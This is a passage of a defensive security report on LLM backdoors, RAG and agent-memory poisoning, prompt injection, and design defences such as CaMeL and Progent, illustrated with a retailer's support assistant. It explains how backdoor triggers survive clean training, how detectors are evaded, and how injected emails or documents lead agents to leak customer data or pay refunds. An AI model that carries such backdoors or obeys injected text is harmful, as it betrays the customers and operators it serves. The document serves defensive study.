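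One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on the victim's computer. With that trigger, the largest agent, which had 4 billion parameters, issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The rate was 51.9% for the mid-sized model and 13.1% for the smallest. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%.

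These figures are higher than single-attempt rates would be because each covers 32 attempts. An agent that issued the command in 8% of independent attempts would do so at least once in 32 attempts about 93% of the time. The measure is still reasonable for an agent that encounters the same trigger many times a day.

At 0.1%, the attacker also needs 100 million poisoned tokens in the training data, compared with 420,000 in the 250-document experiment. Hu and colleagues also tried 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the earlier study's amount. The largest model still issued the command sometimes, so a small amount of poison can survive clean training, but the 92.7% result came from 200 times as much poison.

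By contrast, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that larger models kept less of a planted bias. It used planted public comments to make models favour one named entity over another. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. This poison had no trigger. Clean fine-tuning probably affects such a bias more than a backdoor because it includes ordinary questions, where a general bias shows and can fade, but no examples that contain a secret trigger. How much of a bias survives fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to whether a backdoor would survive.

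Attackers can also design backdoors to survive later clean training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes an attack that selects triggers so that learning the backdoor and learning clean tasks change the model in similar directions. Clean training is then less likely to undo the backdoor.

A defender who suspects a backdoor can try to overwrite it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B, a tool-using model, then trained in a second, harmless backdoor with a trigger they knew. This alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors in 115 experiments. They then trained the model to ignore the known trigger, which disabled almost all the remaining original backdoors. In the more successful version of this second step, the original attack's success rate fell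 below 5% in 21 of 22 runs.

These results are more encouraging than those in *Sleeper Agents*, but they come from a single 8-billion-parameter model, and the attackers had not prepared for the defense. When an attacker installed two to four backdoors together, the harmless backdoor removed only about 36% of them. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the trigger inside a model that had stopped misbehaving. Going back to a clean model is safer when a company can do so.

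### How detectors search for an unknown trigger

Ordinary quality tests do little to detect backdoors. In the command-line experiment, poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for clean ones, and the poisoned agents almost never issued the malicious command without the trigger. A wider set of test prompts can also miss backdoors. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a set covering technical citations, security frameworks, role-play and claims of authority would have caught every backdoor built on one trigger but missed nearly all of those built on another.

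Specialised detectors look for the marks that a backdoor leaves on a model. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft reconstructs the trigger in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue the text, under 510 sampling settings. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoning examples, so some of the outputs may contain the trigger.
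2. It groups similar outputs and collects the fragments that recur in the largest group.
3. It places each fragment in front of a few harmless prompts and scores the model's reaction.
4. It takes the ten best-scoring fragments and compares the model's answers with and without them. A large enough change marks the model as backdoored.

The score in the third step combines three signals. For a candidate fragment x and a harmless prompt p, the scanner averages this sum over the prompts:

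L(x) = average of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)]

A measures the attention from the prompt's words to the fragment. Attention determines how strongly one token influences the processing of another, and backdoored models tend to process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H is the entropy, or randomness, of the output, which drops when a trigger forces a fixed answer. D measures how likely the model's normal answer still is when the fragment is present. The Greek letters are weights. All three terms are low for a working trigger, so the scanner keeps the fragments with the lowest totals.

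The fragment does not have to match the trigger exactly, because many backdoors also respond to parts of it. In one 270-million-parameter model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 20%, at 95% confidence. The scanner also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. It missed backdoors when the trigger was not among the recurring fragments or did not score well enough.

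The final step also needs a measure of the specific harm being tested for. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed outputs and another for insecure code. To find a backdoor that approves refunds, someone would have to write a measure that counts undue refund requests.

The scanner needs the model's files, so the retailer's provider could run it but the retailer could not. It is designed mainly for fixed triggers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore near-matches of its trigger, which would make partial reconstructions useless. The first step also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned training data, which is not guaranteed. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the method on their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of such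 memorisation.

*BAIT*, an older detector by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, looks for the attacker's target output instead of the trigger. It relies on the strong links that a backdoored model learns between the successive words of its target. BAIT adds each token in the vocabulary, one at a time, to a set of ordinary prompts. If the model then continues all the prompts with the same unlikely sentence, that sentence is probably the target. BAIT needs the probabilities of the output tokens but not the model's weights. On 153 models it reached a ROC-AUC of 0.98, meaning that a randomly chosen backdoored model would score as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 98% of the time.

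Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own backdoored models, and it caught 92% of them in one model family, 77% in another and 43% in a third. They also tested ICLScan, which plants dummy backdoors through the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts them. It caught between 0% and 42% in the same families. Bullwinkel and colleagues make a competing tool, but their results are still a good reason to trust detection rates less when developers measure them on models they prepared themselves. BAIT also assumes that the attacker's output is always the same, so it would be poorly suited to detecting a backdoor that approves refunds in varied wording.

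Other detectors examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Haselhorst and colleagues take a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its response to a trigger that is absent from those prompts. The researchers then run both models on a wider set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ. Prompts on topics close to the trigger tend to rank highest, which gives an auditor a clue about what to investigate.

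The method found useful clues in backdoored models from several families. It produces a ranking that a person must interpret, so it has no simple false-alarm rate. The researchers deliberately included a few groups of test prompts close to the triggers, because they expected any large collection to contain similar ones. That is plausible when the trigger is a topic such as Harry Potter, but less so when it is a random string. The researchers also tested an attacker who knew the method and trained the suspect model to resemble the clean one. This attacker could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor, though a different attack might do better.

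A simpler use of activations is to train a probe to recognise when a model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes separated triggered from normal behaviour almost perfectly in sleeper-agent models, even when the probes' training examples did not include the trigger. But a probe can raise an alarm only once the trigger appears in the input, so it is more useful for monitoring a running model than for approving a new one. The signal a probe detects may also not be what causes the behaviour. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, but did not necessarily control the response.

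Defenders can also search a model's weights for a backdoor trigger without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from the fine-tuned model's weights. The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Khilar then trained eight models with a penalty on the signal the detector uses, as an attacker who knew about the detector might. The detector's overall top choice was then wrong, although the trigger still ranked first at some individual places in the weights.

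False alarms can make a scanner impractical even when it finds every backdoor. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a scanner correctly labelled all three backdoored models but marked all five clean ones "suspicious", so a company that rejected every flagged model would have rejected all eight.

Triggers based on meaning are the hardest to detect. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028" in models whose bad behaviour they already knew. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) lists research on triggers scattered across a conversation, and on backdoors that stay inactive until someone fine-tunes the model. A base model with the second kind of backdoor could pass every test and then misbehave once the retailer fine-tuned it on tickets, so the retailer has to test the fine-tuned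 version as well.

No current detector can certify that a model is clean. If a scan flags a model, that is a good reason to reject it, but a scan that finds nothing only modestly lowers the chance that the model is compromised, so limits on the assistant's permissions still matter.

### The retailer's 20,000 tickets

Customers wrote the complaints in these tickets, but staff wrote the replies and decided whether to pay. To teach the model to grant refunds whenever a certain phrase appears, a fraudster would have to use the phrase in many complaints and persuade staff to approve the refunds. If this took 250 tickets, the number from the pretraining experiment, they would make up 1.25% of the set. An attack on fine-tuning may take more or fewer, so the retailer should not treat 250 as a safety threshold.

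The retailer can record the customer account, date and staff member for each ticket, and leave out tickets that lack this information. It can then limit how many tickets any one customer contributes. With a limit of five, a fraudster would need at least 50 accounts to place 250 tickets. Matching delivery addresses and payment details would show that some of those accounts belong to the same person.

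The most valuable check is on the refund decisions. The retailer can keep a granted refund in the training set only if a photograph, a returned item or a warehouse record supports it. This removes the unsupported refunds a fraudster would use to poison the model, whatever the trigger is. It would also discard some honest claims, but a retailer with 20,000 tickets can do without a few thousand. It would not catch a fraudster who actually broke the goods, though having to break them would make the attack expensive.

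A search for suspicious phrases can supplement this check. If staff granted 30% of all refund claims but 78 of the 80 that contained a certain phrase, someone should read those 80 tickets. Many phrases will have innocent explanations, since claims containing "arrived cracked" should be granted more often than those containing "changed my mind".

Automated screening is weaker against triggers that blend in. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) cites an attack in which LLM agents write trigger phrases that fit their context and evade detectors based on GPT models. In the retailer's data, the trigger could be the name of a real kettle. A high refund rate for that kettle might mean poisoning or a bad batch, and only the warehouse records could show which.

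After fine-tuning, the retailer can test the model on past claims with known correct outcomes that it left out of training. It should run each claim through both the base model and the fine-tuned one, with and without the suspicious phrases. If the fine-tuned model approves 2 of 100 undeserving claims normally but 20 when a phrase is present, the retailer should reject the model, remove the tickets that contain the phrase and fine-tune again from the original base. The test needs only the assistant's outputs, so it works with a hosted model, but it covers only the phrases that someone thought to add.

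Once a model passes, the retailer should store a hash of the ticket set with the model's version identifier and test results. It should call the model by its dated version, because the provider can redirect a general name to a newer model. The retailer cannot hash weights it never sees, so it still relies on the provider's promise that the version has not changed. It should screen new tickets the same way before adding them to the training set. When the provider retires the pinned version, the retailer has to fine-tune the replacement and run the tests again before letting it handle refunds.

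## Keeping poisoned content out of document stores and agent memory

The checks on models and tickets happen before the retailer deploys a model, but the document store keeps changing afterwards. Staff add and edit pages while the assistant is running, and a new page can change the next answer without retraining. Some agents also keep a memory, which consists of notes that they write in one conversation and read in later ones. An outsider who gets false content into either store can influence answers long after the original message or upload.

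### The two conditions for a poisoned document

In RAG, software converts each question and each stored passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and gives the model the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) derive two conditions that a poisoned text must meet: the search must return it for the target question, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. For example, a planted page that gives customers five years to return a kettle does no harm if the search never finds it.

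Zou and colleagues chose 100 factual questions from each of three datasets, picked a wrong answer to each question, and added five poisoned texts per question to stores of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. Their attacker could not read the store or query the model. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the application gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions from the three datasets.

Poisoned texts that met only one of the two conditions rarely succeeded. On the Natural Questions dataset, texts that the search always returned but that did nothing to steer the model succeeded on 3% of questions. Texts optimised only to steer the model were never retrieved and succeeded on 2%.

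The setup favoured the attacker, because the system retrieved five passages and the attacker had planted five. On Natural Questions, about 96% of the retrieved passages were poisoned.

### Fuller stores and stronger retrieval

In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) later expanded the document stores with more passages that contained the correct answers. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% on the Natural Questions dataset and from 81% to 20% on the HotpotQA dataset. The retailer could get some of this benefit by stating its returns deadline on several approved pages, though staff would have to update all the pages together.

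CorruptRAG, an attack that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, held up better. It is designed to work with a single poisoned text per question, and one version still succeeded on 50% and 47% of questions in the fuller stores. The attack and the benchmark share a lead author, so an independent test would be useful.

Many real systems split documents into short passages and use a second model, called a reranker, to reorder the search results. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) found that these steps weaken older attacks. At the smallest passage size they tried, PoisonedRAG documents kept a median of 32% of their original relevance score, too little to survive reranking. Documents from an attack they designed for such systems kept 81%. Splitting may also do little against short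 texts. Zou and colleagues aimed for false statements of about 30 words, which would fit in one passage in many stores.

Combining embedding search with keyword search also helps. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) ran 50 attacks, each with a pair of planted documents, on a store of 67,941 documents from a security forum. Embedding search alone returned both planted documents in 38% of attacks, and the combined search returned both in none. But 20–44% of attacks succeeded when the attacker expected combined search and targeted both methods.

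A planted page can do damage even if the model's answer does not repeat its claims. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) points out that a document that resembles the question can displace legitimate evidence. If the assistant reads five passages, five unhelpful pages about returns could leave no room for the actual returns policy.

### How memory makes one bad input last

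Suppose the retailer gives its assistant a memory so that returning customers don't have to repeat themselves. An email could lead the assistant to save the note "this customer never has to send damaged goods back". The note would still be in memory in the next conversation, even though the email would no longer be in the input.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) measured three stages of a memory poisoning attack: writing the false memory, retrieving it later and acting on it. The attacker controlled only a document that the user asked the assistant to read. When the false memory concerned preferences or beliefs, GPT-5.5 saved it in 99.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2%. When it was meant to change what an agent did, the rates were 91.5% and 6.5%. Having a separate memory manager decide what to save lowered GPT-5.5's rate for preferences and beliefs from 99.8% to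 75.0%.

The saved memories mostly stayed inactive until a related subject came up. The memory manager retrieved saved preferences and beliefs for 90–95% of related questions and 3–8% of unrelated ones. Across all three stages, the attack succeeded in 41–74% of related conversations, depending on the model, and in 3–66% of related agent tasks. A tester who asked only general questions would miss most of these attacks.

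In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five memory systems, using GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. They poisoned one tool result in the first session, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. When the poison was optimised for each memory system, the agent showed the behaviour the attacker wanted in at least one later session in 30–71% of runs. The range was 0–45% in longer runs with more varied tasks, where the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, so an agent with a nearly empty memory appears more exposed.

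The poison also spread when an agent acted on a false memory and recorded what it had done. This created a second poisoned entry, which deleting the original would not have removed. In the runs with optimised poison, 37–63% of the later sessions that retrieved any poison retrieved at least some of it from these newer entries.

Success rates from different memory-poisoning studies are hard to compare. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) counts an attack as successful once the malicious entry is in memory, and measures its effect on later answers separately. For example, if 80% of attempts wrote an entry and half of those entries affected a later answer, the reported success rate would be 80%, but only 40% of attempts would have affected an answer. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cautions that an earlier attack's reported success rate, over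 70% on most datasets, came from largely idealised settings.

### Controlling what enters the document store

Research has concentrated on filters, prompts and retrieval methods, so there is little experimental evidence on who should be allowed to write to a store. The argument for write controls is that the search cannot return a page that never entered the store.

The retailer could divide its documents into separate indexes and let each kind of question search only some of them:

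| Index | Contents | Who can add to it | What the assistant uses it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Returns and refund rules | Two managers, who approve each other's changes | Refunds and deadlines |
| Product | Manufacturers' manuals | Catalogue staff, after review | How a product works |
| Outside | Customer reviews and forwarded emails | Support staff, after quarantine | Reported faults, never refunds |

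Storing policies and product manuals in separate indexes keeps a sentence about refunds hidden in a kettle manual out of searches for the returns policy, however closely it matches the question. The software should choose the index based on the task, because an injected instruction might cause the model to search the wrong one. Separate indexes do not stop someone with a manager's stolen password from changing a policy, so policy changes need a second manager's approval.

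Each stored passage needs a source label. When the software splits a 60-page manual into 200 passages, it should copy the document's identifier, supplier, version and approval date into database fields for each one, because a label on the first page would not carry over to the other passages. The label should be kept separate from the text, where anyone could fake it by typing "approved by head office". If a staff note quotes a customer's email, the note should carry the email's lower trust level.

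Operators can quarantine new outside content so that the assistant cannot search it. Passing an automated scan is not enough to justify releasing it. In the 2025 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found that detectors had a negligible effect on most attacks. Methods that combined detection with other measures did better but gave only partial protection.

The retailer can also test new documents for the two conditions a successful attack needs. It can list its 100 most important questions, such as how long customers have to return goods, and run them on a test copy of the document store with and without the new document. If the document appears in the results for a refund question, or changes the answer, a person should read it. This test will miss attacks on questions that are not on the list, but the retailer knows which wrong answers would cost it the most and can include those questions.

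### Controlling what enters memory

Telling the assistant not to save anything from outside content does not reliably keep poisoned content out of its memory. When Pulipaka and colleagues tested a plain instruction, GPT-5.5 still saved 94.6% of the false preferences and beliefs. An optimised instruction cut the rate to 1.2%, but an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, raised it to 15.2%. For Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model, the adaptive attack raised the rate from 6.2% to 64.6%.

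Software outside the model can set firmer limits. The retailer could allow only two kinds of memory entry, the customer's preferred language and contact method, each with a fixed list of values. The software would then reject a note about refunds, regardless of what the model wrote. Entitlements such as an approved refund belong in the order system, where staff already control them. Each customer should also have a separate memory, so one customer's false entry cannot reach another customer's memory.

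An assistant that needs free-text memories also needs stricter rules about their sources. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences, and poisoned memories shifted 55–67% of their answers towards the attacker's target. Entries from tool results or other agents did more damage than entries from users. The retailer could therefore block memory writes whenever the input contains an email or outside document, or hold each proposed entry until someone approves it. The reviewer should see both the entry and its source. Approval works best when requests are rare, because people who see dozens of harmless entries a day will stop reading them.

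Expiry limits how long an undetected poisoned entry can do harm. If entries last 90 days, a false one saved on 1 March is deleted by the end of May. Any entry the agent derives from it must keep the same expiry date, or the agent could preserve the false content indefinitely by rewriting it.

The copying that Yang and colleagues observed makes deleting entries by source harder. Each memory entry needs a record of every document, message and earlier entry that was in the model's input when the agent wrote it. Suppose a malicious email produced one entry, and the agent wrote 12 more with that entry in its input. The retailer should remove all 13, along with anything the agent later wrote with any of them in its input. Some of these entries will be harmless, but separating them reliably would take a person's time. If the records are incomplete, it is safer to restore a copy of the memory from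 before the email arrived.

### Answering from each passage separately

Some poisoned content will get past these controls. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a method for limiting its influence. The software asks the model the question once for each retrieved passage, instead of supplying all the passages together, and then combines the answers. A poisoned passage can therefore corrupt only the answer based on it.

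The simplest way to combine answers is a vote. Suppose a customer asks whether she can return an opened kettle, and the software retrieves ten passages. Eight lead to "yes" and two to "no". An attacker who corrupts two of the "yes" passages can change both votes to "no", but "yes" still wins 6 to 4. If the original vote was 7 to 3, the same attack produces a 5 to 5 tie.

Each corrupted passage can take one vote from the leading answer and give one to the runner-up, so the lead shrinks by two. With *a* votes for the leading answer, *b* for the runner-up and *c* corrupted passages, the leading answer is certain to win if

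a − b > 2c

The lead must be greater than 4, so 8 to 2 is enough, with a lead of 6, but 7 to 3 is not, with a lead of exactly 4. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker writes, but only if the number of corrupted passages stays within the assumed limit.

Voting works for yes-or-no answers but not for free text, because two correct answers may use different words. For short answers, one version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each response, keeps those that appear often enough, and asks the model to answer from the keywords alone.

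With one corrupted passage out of ten, the voting defence from Xiang and colleagues guarantees a correct answer to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer questions. In tests with actual attacks, it cut the attack success rate from 37–100% to 15% or less. The models used were Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, which are now old. Newer models would change the accuracy figures, but the arithmetic of the vote would stay the same.

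The method also needs enough good passages. Zhang and colleagues, who designed CorruptRAG, sampled 50 Natural Questions queries and found that most had fewer than three relevant passages among the top five. If only two passages state the retailer's deadline and the others lead to "I don't know", two false passages are enough to tie the vote. The retailer can make this harder by using the source labels to allow only one vote per document, so a long false document cannot supply several.

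Ten passages require ten model calls instead of one, and the keyword version adds an eleventh. Because the calls are short and can run in parallel, response times were only 1.16 to 3.65 times as long in tests by Xiang and colleagues. A retailer that pays by the token also pays for the instructions and question again with each passage. If they take 500 tokens and each passage takes 300, one combined request uses 3,500 input tokens and ten separate ones use 8,000.

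A defence can also introduce errors. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without poison, and with and without a defence. They found that existing defences prevented some attacks but also produced the attacker's answer in cases where the undefended system had not. If a defence stops 30 attacks and causes 5 new failures, the overall attack success rate reflects only the net reduction of 25. The retailer should therefore compare the answers question by question before adopting voting.

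The main weakness is questions that need several passages. For example, a customer may ask whether she can return a faulty kettle she bought in a sale 40 days ago. One passage covers sale items, another covers faulty goods and a third covers the deadline, so no single passage gives the answer. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage could answer, and suggest splitting harder ones into simpler parts.

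Passages can also be grouped, with one vote per group, but this leaves fewer votes. Ten passages in groups of up to three make four groups. If all four would otherwise agree, one corrupted passage can reduce the vote to 3 to 1, and two in different groups can force a tie. For the sale kettle, the retailer would do better to search only the policy index and give the model all the relevant passages at once. The answer then depends on how well the retailer controls changes to that index.

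## Limiting the damage a hijacked model can do

Checks on models, documents and memory all miss some attacks, so the retailer needs to assume, as Vassilev and colleagues advise, that the model's output may be malicious. One way to do this is to imagine a stranger choosing every tool call the assistant makes. With the current tools, the stranger could send himself any customer's records and trigger repeated refunds. Tighter permissions and narrower tools would prevent both, though the model would be as easy to hijack as before.

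### Three conditions for a serious loss

Indirect prompt injection usually causes a serious loss only when an application meets three conditions at once. It reads content that outsiders can write, it has access to sensitive data or powers, and it can send data out or change something. The support assistant meets all three, because it reads strangers' emails, can look up any order, and can send email and pay refunds. Removing any one condition breaks the attack on customer records:

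| Condition removed | What the assistant does instead | What the malicious email achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Outside content | Works only from staff requests and approved policy pages | Nothing, because the model never reads it |
| Sensitive data and powers | Answers emails from public manuals and the returns policy | At most, a copy of a manual that anyone can download |
| Ways to send data or change something | Reads emails and orders, but only shows staff a draft | The records appear on a staff member's screen and go no further |

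Each version gives up something useful, so the retailer would probably divide the work among several assistants with different permissions.

Counting conditions is a good first test of a design, but it can miss some harm. An assistant that cannot send anything could still show staff a false summary of a complaint, which might lead them to pay a refund. The conditions can also be met across several sessions. If one session saves a poisoned memory and a later session with access to orders reads it, the retailer has to count the two sessions as one system.

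Some ways for data to get out are also easy to overlook. An assistant with no email tool may still meet the third condition because of the web page that displays its replies. Many chat windows display formatted text and load images automatically. To load an image, the browser sends its web address to the server that hosts it, so an address that contains a customer's details delivers them to whoever runs that server, even if the customer clicks nothing. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which attackers extracted data through image loading, and other work in which an injection made a model send a user's uploaded data to an attacker's address.

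### Permissions and limits in ordinary code

Since the model cannot enforce the boundary between instructions and data, the surrounding software has to limit what the model's output can do.

The most important control is to run each tool with the user's permissions rather than the application's. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) groups prompt injection with confused-deputy attacks, in which a program with broad authority uses it for someone who has none. The support assistant is such a program, because it can read every order while the customer writing to it should see only her own. When she logs in, the retailer's server can attach her identity to every order lookup, so that the model has no field in which to name another customer. A hijacked chat session can then reach only her orders, even if the database holds those of 80,000 customers.

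Tools also need narrow functions. A tool that returns only the status and delivery date of one order exposes far less to a hijacked model than a tool that can run any query on the whole database. In a list of security controls for AI products, RAND, a US research organisation, recommends giving each application its own access token with the minimum necessary privileges, restricting the model's access to networks and internal services, and validating the model's output with deterministic code. Deterministic code always gives the same result for the same input, so an attacker cannot use persuasive text to obtain an exception. For a refund, such code can read the price from the order record and ignore any amount that the model supplies.

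Outbound controls block routes that the designer did not intend for sending data out. The retailer can restrict the chat page so that it loads images only from the retailer's own servers and turns only approved addresses into links. It can also block all network connections from the server that runs the tools, except those to the order, payment and mail systems. A list of permitted addresses is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because an attacker can register a new address in minutes. The retailer should still check what each permitted site does, because data can also leave through a site that lets strangers upload files or forwards visitors elsewhere.

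A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a program can reach only certain files and connections. It is valuable for agents that run code because it keeps a malicious script away from the rest of the computer, but it does not prevent misuse of a permitted channel. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email, where an injected prompt can still send out sensitive data in a plausible-looking message. The support assistant runs no code and needs to send email, so a sandbox would add little to its network restrictions.

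### Human approval and fatigue

Some decisions require judgement that code cannot provide, such as whether a photograph really shows a broken kettle. The retailer can have staff approve actions that depend on these decisions, but, as with memory entries, reviewers stop reading when requests are frequent. If the assistant proposes 400 refunds a day, reviewing them at two minutes each would take more than 13 hours of staff time. If two of the 400 come from attacks, reviewers would see 199 genuine requests for every malicious one.

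Code can settle the easy refund requests first. If it pays 340 small refunds under strict limits, staff have only 60 requests to review, which takes two hours. The limits must be low enough that the retailer can afford the losses from an attack that stays just below them.

The content of the approval screen matters as much as the number of requests. A hijacked model could write "customer returned the item" beside a refund claim when nothing was returned, so the facts on the screen should come from the order and warehouse records. The screen should also show the exact amount and the receiving account. The payment system must then carry out only that transaction, because approval gives little protection if the model can change the details afterwards.

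### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

These controls restrict individual tools. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues went further with CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a design that prevents untrusted text from adding tool calls to the agent's plan. It builds on Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern, which divides the work between a privileged model that can use tools and a quarantined model that cannot.

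Suppose an employee types, "Find the supplier's latest email about the kettle recall and send the recall date to the warehouse manager." CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

1. The privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the supplier's email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the email, extracts the date and sends it to the manager.
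2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It fetches the email and stores it in a variable that the privileged model never sees.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the date. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores the date with two labels, called capabilities. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), these record where a value came from (its sources) and who may read it (its readers).
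5. Before the message goes out, the interpreter runs a security policy. This is a small function that receives the proposed tool call, its arguments and their labels, and returns either "allow" or "deny".

Now suppose the supplier's email contains a hidden command to send the customer list to an outside address. The quarantined model may follow the command, but it can only return text in place of the date. The manager might receive a wrong date or a strange sentence, but the customer list won't be sent because no line of the program fetches it.

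The labels deal with a different danger, where a program legitimately reads a private file and later sends an email to an address that an attacker might have influenced. The interpreter tracks which values depend on which others, so text that the program builds from the file keeps the file's restrictions. A policy can then block the program from sending that text to anyone who isn't a permitted reader.

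*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee. An agent has control-flow integrity if it can only follow a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data may select one of the branches already in the plan, but it cannot create a new one. An agent is "CaMeL-secure" under a given set of policies if it has control-flow integrity and also enforces those policies on every tool call. Somebody has to write the policies, and enforcing weak ones adds little protection.

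### AgentDojo results for CaMeL and its alternatives

AgentDojo is a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks and plants attacks in the data they read. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared CaMeL with three other designs on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks. It left out the office tasks because agents often completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's.

Progent, from 2025, lets the agent plan as it works but restricts which tools it may call. A second model derives the restrictions from the user's request and can revise them during the task, and a rule-based check enforces them. For a request to pay an electricity bill, the rules might allow one payment and no emails. DRIFT, also from 2025, uses a second model to plan the expected sequence of tool calls and judge whether each new call fits it. ROPE, a 2026 design that shares some authors with the comparison,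 tracks the origin of sensitive values, such as a payee's account number, and blocks a call if the value came from untrusted content instead of the user.

The table gives results for GPT-5.4-mini on 57 tasks and 389 combinations of a task and an attack. The fixed attack uses the benchmark's standard text. For the adapted attack, another model rewrote the text over six rounds, with each version's success rate as its only feedback.

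| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Fixed attack success | Adapted attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 6.9% | 8.7% |
| CaMeL | 52.6% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Progent | 73.7% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| DRIFT | 50.9% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| ROPE | 66.7% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

CaMeL reduced the number of successful adapted attacks from 34 to 7, and Progent to 6. The agent completed 44 of the 57 tasks with no defense, 42 with Progent and 30 with CaMeL. On these figures alone, Progent would be the better choice.

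Other results favour CaMeL. With GPT-4o-mini, an older model that is much easier to hijack, the adapted attack succeeded in 52.4% of cases without a defence, 7.7% with Progent and none with CaMeL. Across all five models, attacks succeeded against CaMeL only on travel tasks, never on banking or Slack tasks. Progent's figures may also be too favourable. To save money, the researchers developed their attacks against a version of Progent that used a different second model from the one in the final test, so an attacker who practised on the real configuration might do better.

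The drop in completed tasks with CaMeL is much harder to defend. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by between 25 and 51 percentage points, depending on the model, although *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits it with "comparable task performance". The largest drop was with DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which completed 89.5% of tasks without a defence and 38.6% with CaMeL. Progent lowered the completion rate by between 4 and 11 points.

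CaMeL seems to lower task completion less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial tasks for groups of agents. Completion fell by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code for data it has not seen. An ordinary agent can work out the structure of a tool's result by looking at it, but CaMeL needs a description of that structure in advance. The researchers had to add these descriptions to every tool, and a developer would have to do the same.

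Progent's advantage also depends on the tasks. On AgentDyn, a more open-ended benchmark, agents using Progent completed 6.7% of tasks with GPT-4o-mini and 1.7% with Gemini-2.5-Flash, compared with 46.7% and 36.7% without a defence. Agents using ROPE completed 43.3% and 25.0%. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn because it would have needed extensive policies for each group of tasks. They cite the benchmark's creators, who report that CaMeL allowed no attacks but also completed no tasks, so its attack success rate of zero means little.

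### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a system in which a coordinating agent gave instructions to two others, one that handled a database and one that handled messages. All three used CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The researchers hid a malicious instruction in the database.

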